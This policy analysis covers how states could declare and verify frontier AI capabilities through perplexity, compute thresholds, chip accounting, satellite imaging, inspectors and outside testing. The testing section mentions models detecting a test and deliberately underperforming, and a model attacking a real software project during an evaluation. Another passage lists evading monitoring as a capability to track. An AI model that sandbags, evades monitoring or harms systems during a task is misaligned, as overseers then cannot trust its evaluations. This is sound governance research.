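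METR, an American organisation that evaluates models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It mainly rates a model by the length of the tasks the model completes in half of its attempts, measured as the time a skilled person would need. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. To find the limits of such models, evaluators need even longer tasks and skilled people to attempt them for comparison.

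Declaring the computing used to train a model avoids much of this, because developers can count it. But the computing needed for a given level of ability falls every year, by about threefold according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

Thresholds can also start out too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law also counts later fine-tuning, so it may still cover some of these models, but a treaty that copied the figure could miss models it was meant to cover.

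### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over whether one number could track the progress of frontier models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three such tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. They often quote its logarithm, called the loss.

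On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using perplexity to compare developers. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity would suit a declaration because a state could report it in one line and readers could follow it over time.

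In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and three drawbacks. The first is that perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, as reported by 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* and Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

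| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A government that declared only perplexity in those years could have truthfully reported almost no progress while its developers were turning chatbots into systems that reason through hard problems.

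Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the number by changing their training to make the number look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss a milder one. Suppose a model's true perplexity is 8, and its developer trains it to give a one-in-a-billion probability to the right answer on 1% of tokens. Its perplexity rises to about 9.6, but it remains just as good at nearly everything.

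To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would still be unclear, because a developer may have ordinary engineering reasons to change how its model splits text into tokens, which also alters the score.

A developer can easily make a model look worse at predicting text, but can make it look better only by improving it or training it on the test text. A low declared perplexity, which indicates better prediction, is therefore more believable than a high one, but a state that wanted to avoid limits would declare a high one.

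The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend.

These objections count against using perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a competent third party judges compliance, and they think such a body could fairly easily build a shared test set for all developers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, roughly estimates how much progress perplexity leaves out. Among openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the leading open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, declaring perplexity would miss about half of the progress.

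Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Other governments would care more about these than about perplexity, but the measurements depend on which tests are used and how much effort goes into them.

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

Suppose states declared AI capabilities on the same schedule as the biological returns, by 15 April for the previous calendar year. When a return arrived on that date, a test result from 31 December would be 3.5 months old and one from 1 January would be 15.5 months old. METR found that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the length will grow about 2-fold in 3.5 months and about 20-fold in 15.5 months.

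| Test result | When someone reads it | Age in months | Growth in task length since |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 31 December | The day the return arrives | 3.5 | 2-fold |
| From 1 January | The day the return arrives | 15.5 | 20-fold |
| From 31 December | Just before the next return | 15.5 | 20-fold |
| From 1 January | Just before the next return | 27.5 | 200-fold |

If the best model could complete 27-hour tasks at the end of December, the best model would complete tasks of about 53 hours by the time the return arrived. Just before the next return, it would complete tasks of about 530 hours, or three months of full-time work. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so models' ability to help with biological weapons may grow at a different rate, and a model that completes tasks 20 times as long isn't necessarily 20 times as dangerous. But a yearly return would still describe models that developers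 had already surpassed.

For the newest information never to be more than one doubling time old, states would have to report every three months, within about 18 days of the end of each quarter. Large developers must already send California a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, so some of the material for a US declaration exists, although it goes to the state government rather than the federal government. Hardware changes more slowly because large data centres take many months to build, so a yearly report on them might be enough.

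### Counting chips

Inspectors could check a state's declaration of its chips with a material balance. They would add the country's production to its net imports, subtract scrapped chips, and compare the result with what they find in declared data centres. This would catch a state that left out a large data centre or understated its size. Few companies make advanced chips, so records of many sales exist outside the buyer's country.

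Small errors in counting chips would still leave room for a good deal of undeclared training. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run might use half of that. Sixteen chips, the most MIRI's drafts allow outside declared sites, would need four years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could finish the same run in just over two days, though a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them nearly eight months. Chip accounting would therefore be much better for enforcing a high threshold than the low one MIRI wants.

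A chip count also does not show what the chips are used for or who uses them. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the chips appear in Malaysia's inventory. A complete inventory would also reveal the location and size of every large data centre, and after the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites, some governments would see it as a list of targets.

The method only partly works today. Export records show where many chips went, but smugglers have moved others, and there is no international register of chips. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through police work, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. They doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

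### Electricity and satellite images

Data centres use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A developer needs about 26,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site uses about 36 megawatts. A site of that size needs substantial grid connections and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Foreign analysts could catch a state that failed to declare the site, or that declared it idle while its heat output matched full power.

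They would probably miss a training run of 10²⁴ operations over the same 90 days. It would need only about 260 chips, which would fit inside an ordinary office building or factory, and 0.4 megawatts, roughly what 300 American homes use. Satellites also can't distinguish a data centre that trains new models from one that runs existing ones for customers.

Satellite imaging already works for large sites and needs nobody's consent. The observed state doesn't have to reveal any secrets, although the observer may not want to publish an image that shows how good its satellites are. Most countries would have to depend on commercial images or what their allies choose to share.

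### Inspectors in data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre could check whether a state has made false statements about how the site is used. For example, a state might declare that a site only runs existing models for customers (inference) when it is training a new one. Under the MIRI proposal, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips so they could distinguish inference from training.

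Training is getting harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, so part of a training run looks like serving users. Inspectors would also miss sites that the state had not declared, as they did in Syria. Even if they monitored every chip, they might still not know what the finished model can do.

This method could expose more commercial secrets than the other three, because training code and data are among a developer's most valuable property. The draft treaty limits the risk by logging access to data and by having the agency keep declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. Other states would then depend on the agency's word, much as they depend on the IAEA's about nuclear material, and one dishonest inspector could still do great damage.

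Inspectors can count chips today, but reliable ways to verify what the chips are computing without seeing almost everything are still at an early stage. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to replace some inspections, but the coalition would have to develop those devices. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its frontier data centres.

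### Outside and joint testing

Only tests of the model itself can directly contradict a statement about its capabilities. If a state declares that a model cannot help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and outside testers get it to carry one out, the declaration is wrong. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the declaration is right, because the testers may have tried too few times, the model may have detected the test and underperformed, or the state may have submitted a weakened copy. To rule out a weakened copy, testers would need a way to check that theirs matches the one in use. Even then, they would learn nothing about models the state had not shown them.

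Thorough testing requires a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which is dangerous to send abroad. The results are also sensitive, because a rival could learn from them which model is worth stealing. Testing can itself be dangerous. During an evaluation by the British institute, a model attacked a real software project.

Outside testing already works where the developer consents. Britain's institute tests leading American models, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Anyone can download and test openly released models, which include many of China's best, so foreign governments don't need Beijing's permission to test those. They would need it for unreleased models, and joint US–Chinese tests of such models are still only an idea. The two governments could start by agreeing on test questions that each would run at home. Each would reveal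 little to the other, but would have to trust the other's account of the results.

### Whether to start without verification

Governments could begin exchanging declarations long before these methods are ready. Scher and colleagues suggest working in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, because past arms control developed this way and nobody will sign the full agreement now. As with the biological returns, officials can learn what their own country has by preparing unverified declarations, and other governments can ask questions about them. A declaration that later proves false can also be used as evidence of bad faith.

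The opposite worry is that declarations will make governments complacent. Leaders might postpone inspections, cut intelligence spending or ease export controls in return for statements that nobody has checked. An early lie can also be hard to take back, as it was for the Soviet Union.

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. They stressed the need for robust verification, incentives to join, enforcement and ways to adapt as technology changes. The Soviet and Iraqi cases support their point about verification, though it is easier to apply to chips than to AI capabilities.

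Early declarations should not earn concessions, because the danger of false assurance is greatest when a state gets something valuable for an unchecked statement. They could focus on facts that inspectors may be able to check later, such as the location of data centres and the number of chips on a fixed date. Officials would have a reason to report the first chip count honestly if they expect inspectors within a few years, but not if they expect the talks to fail. South Korean officials had a similar reason in 2004 to be honest about their country's uranium experiments.
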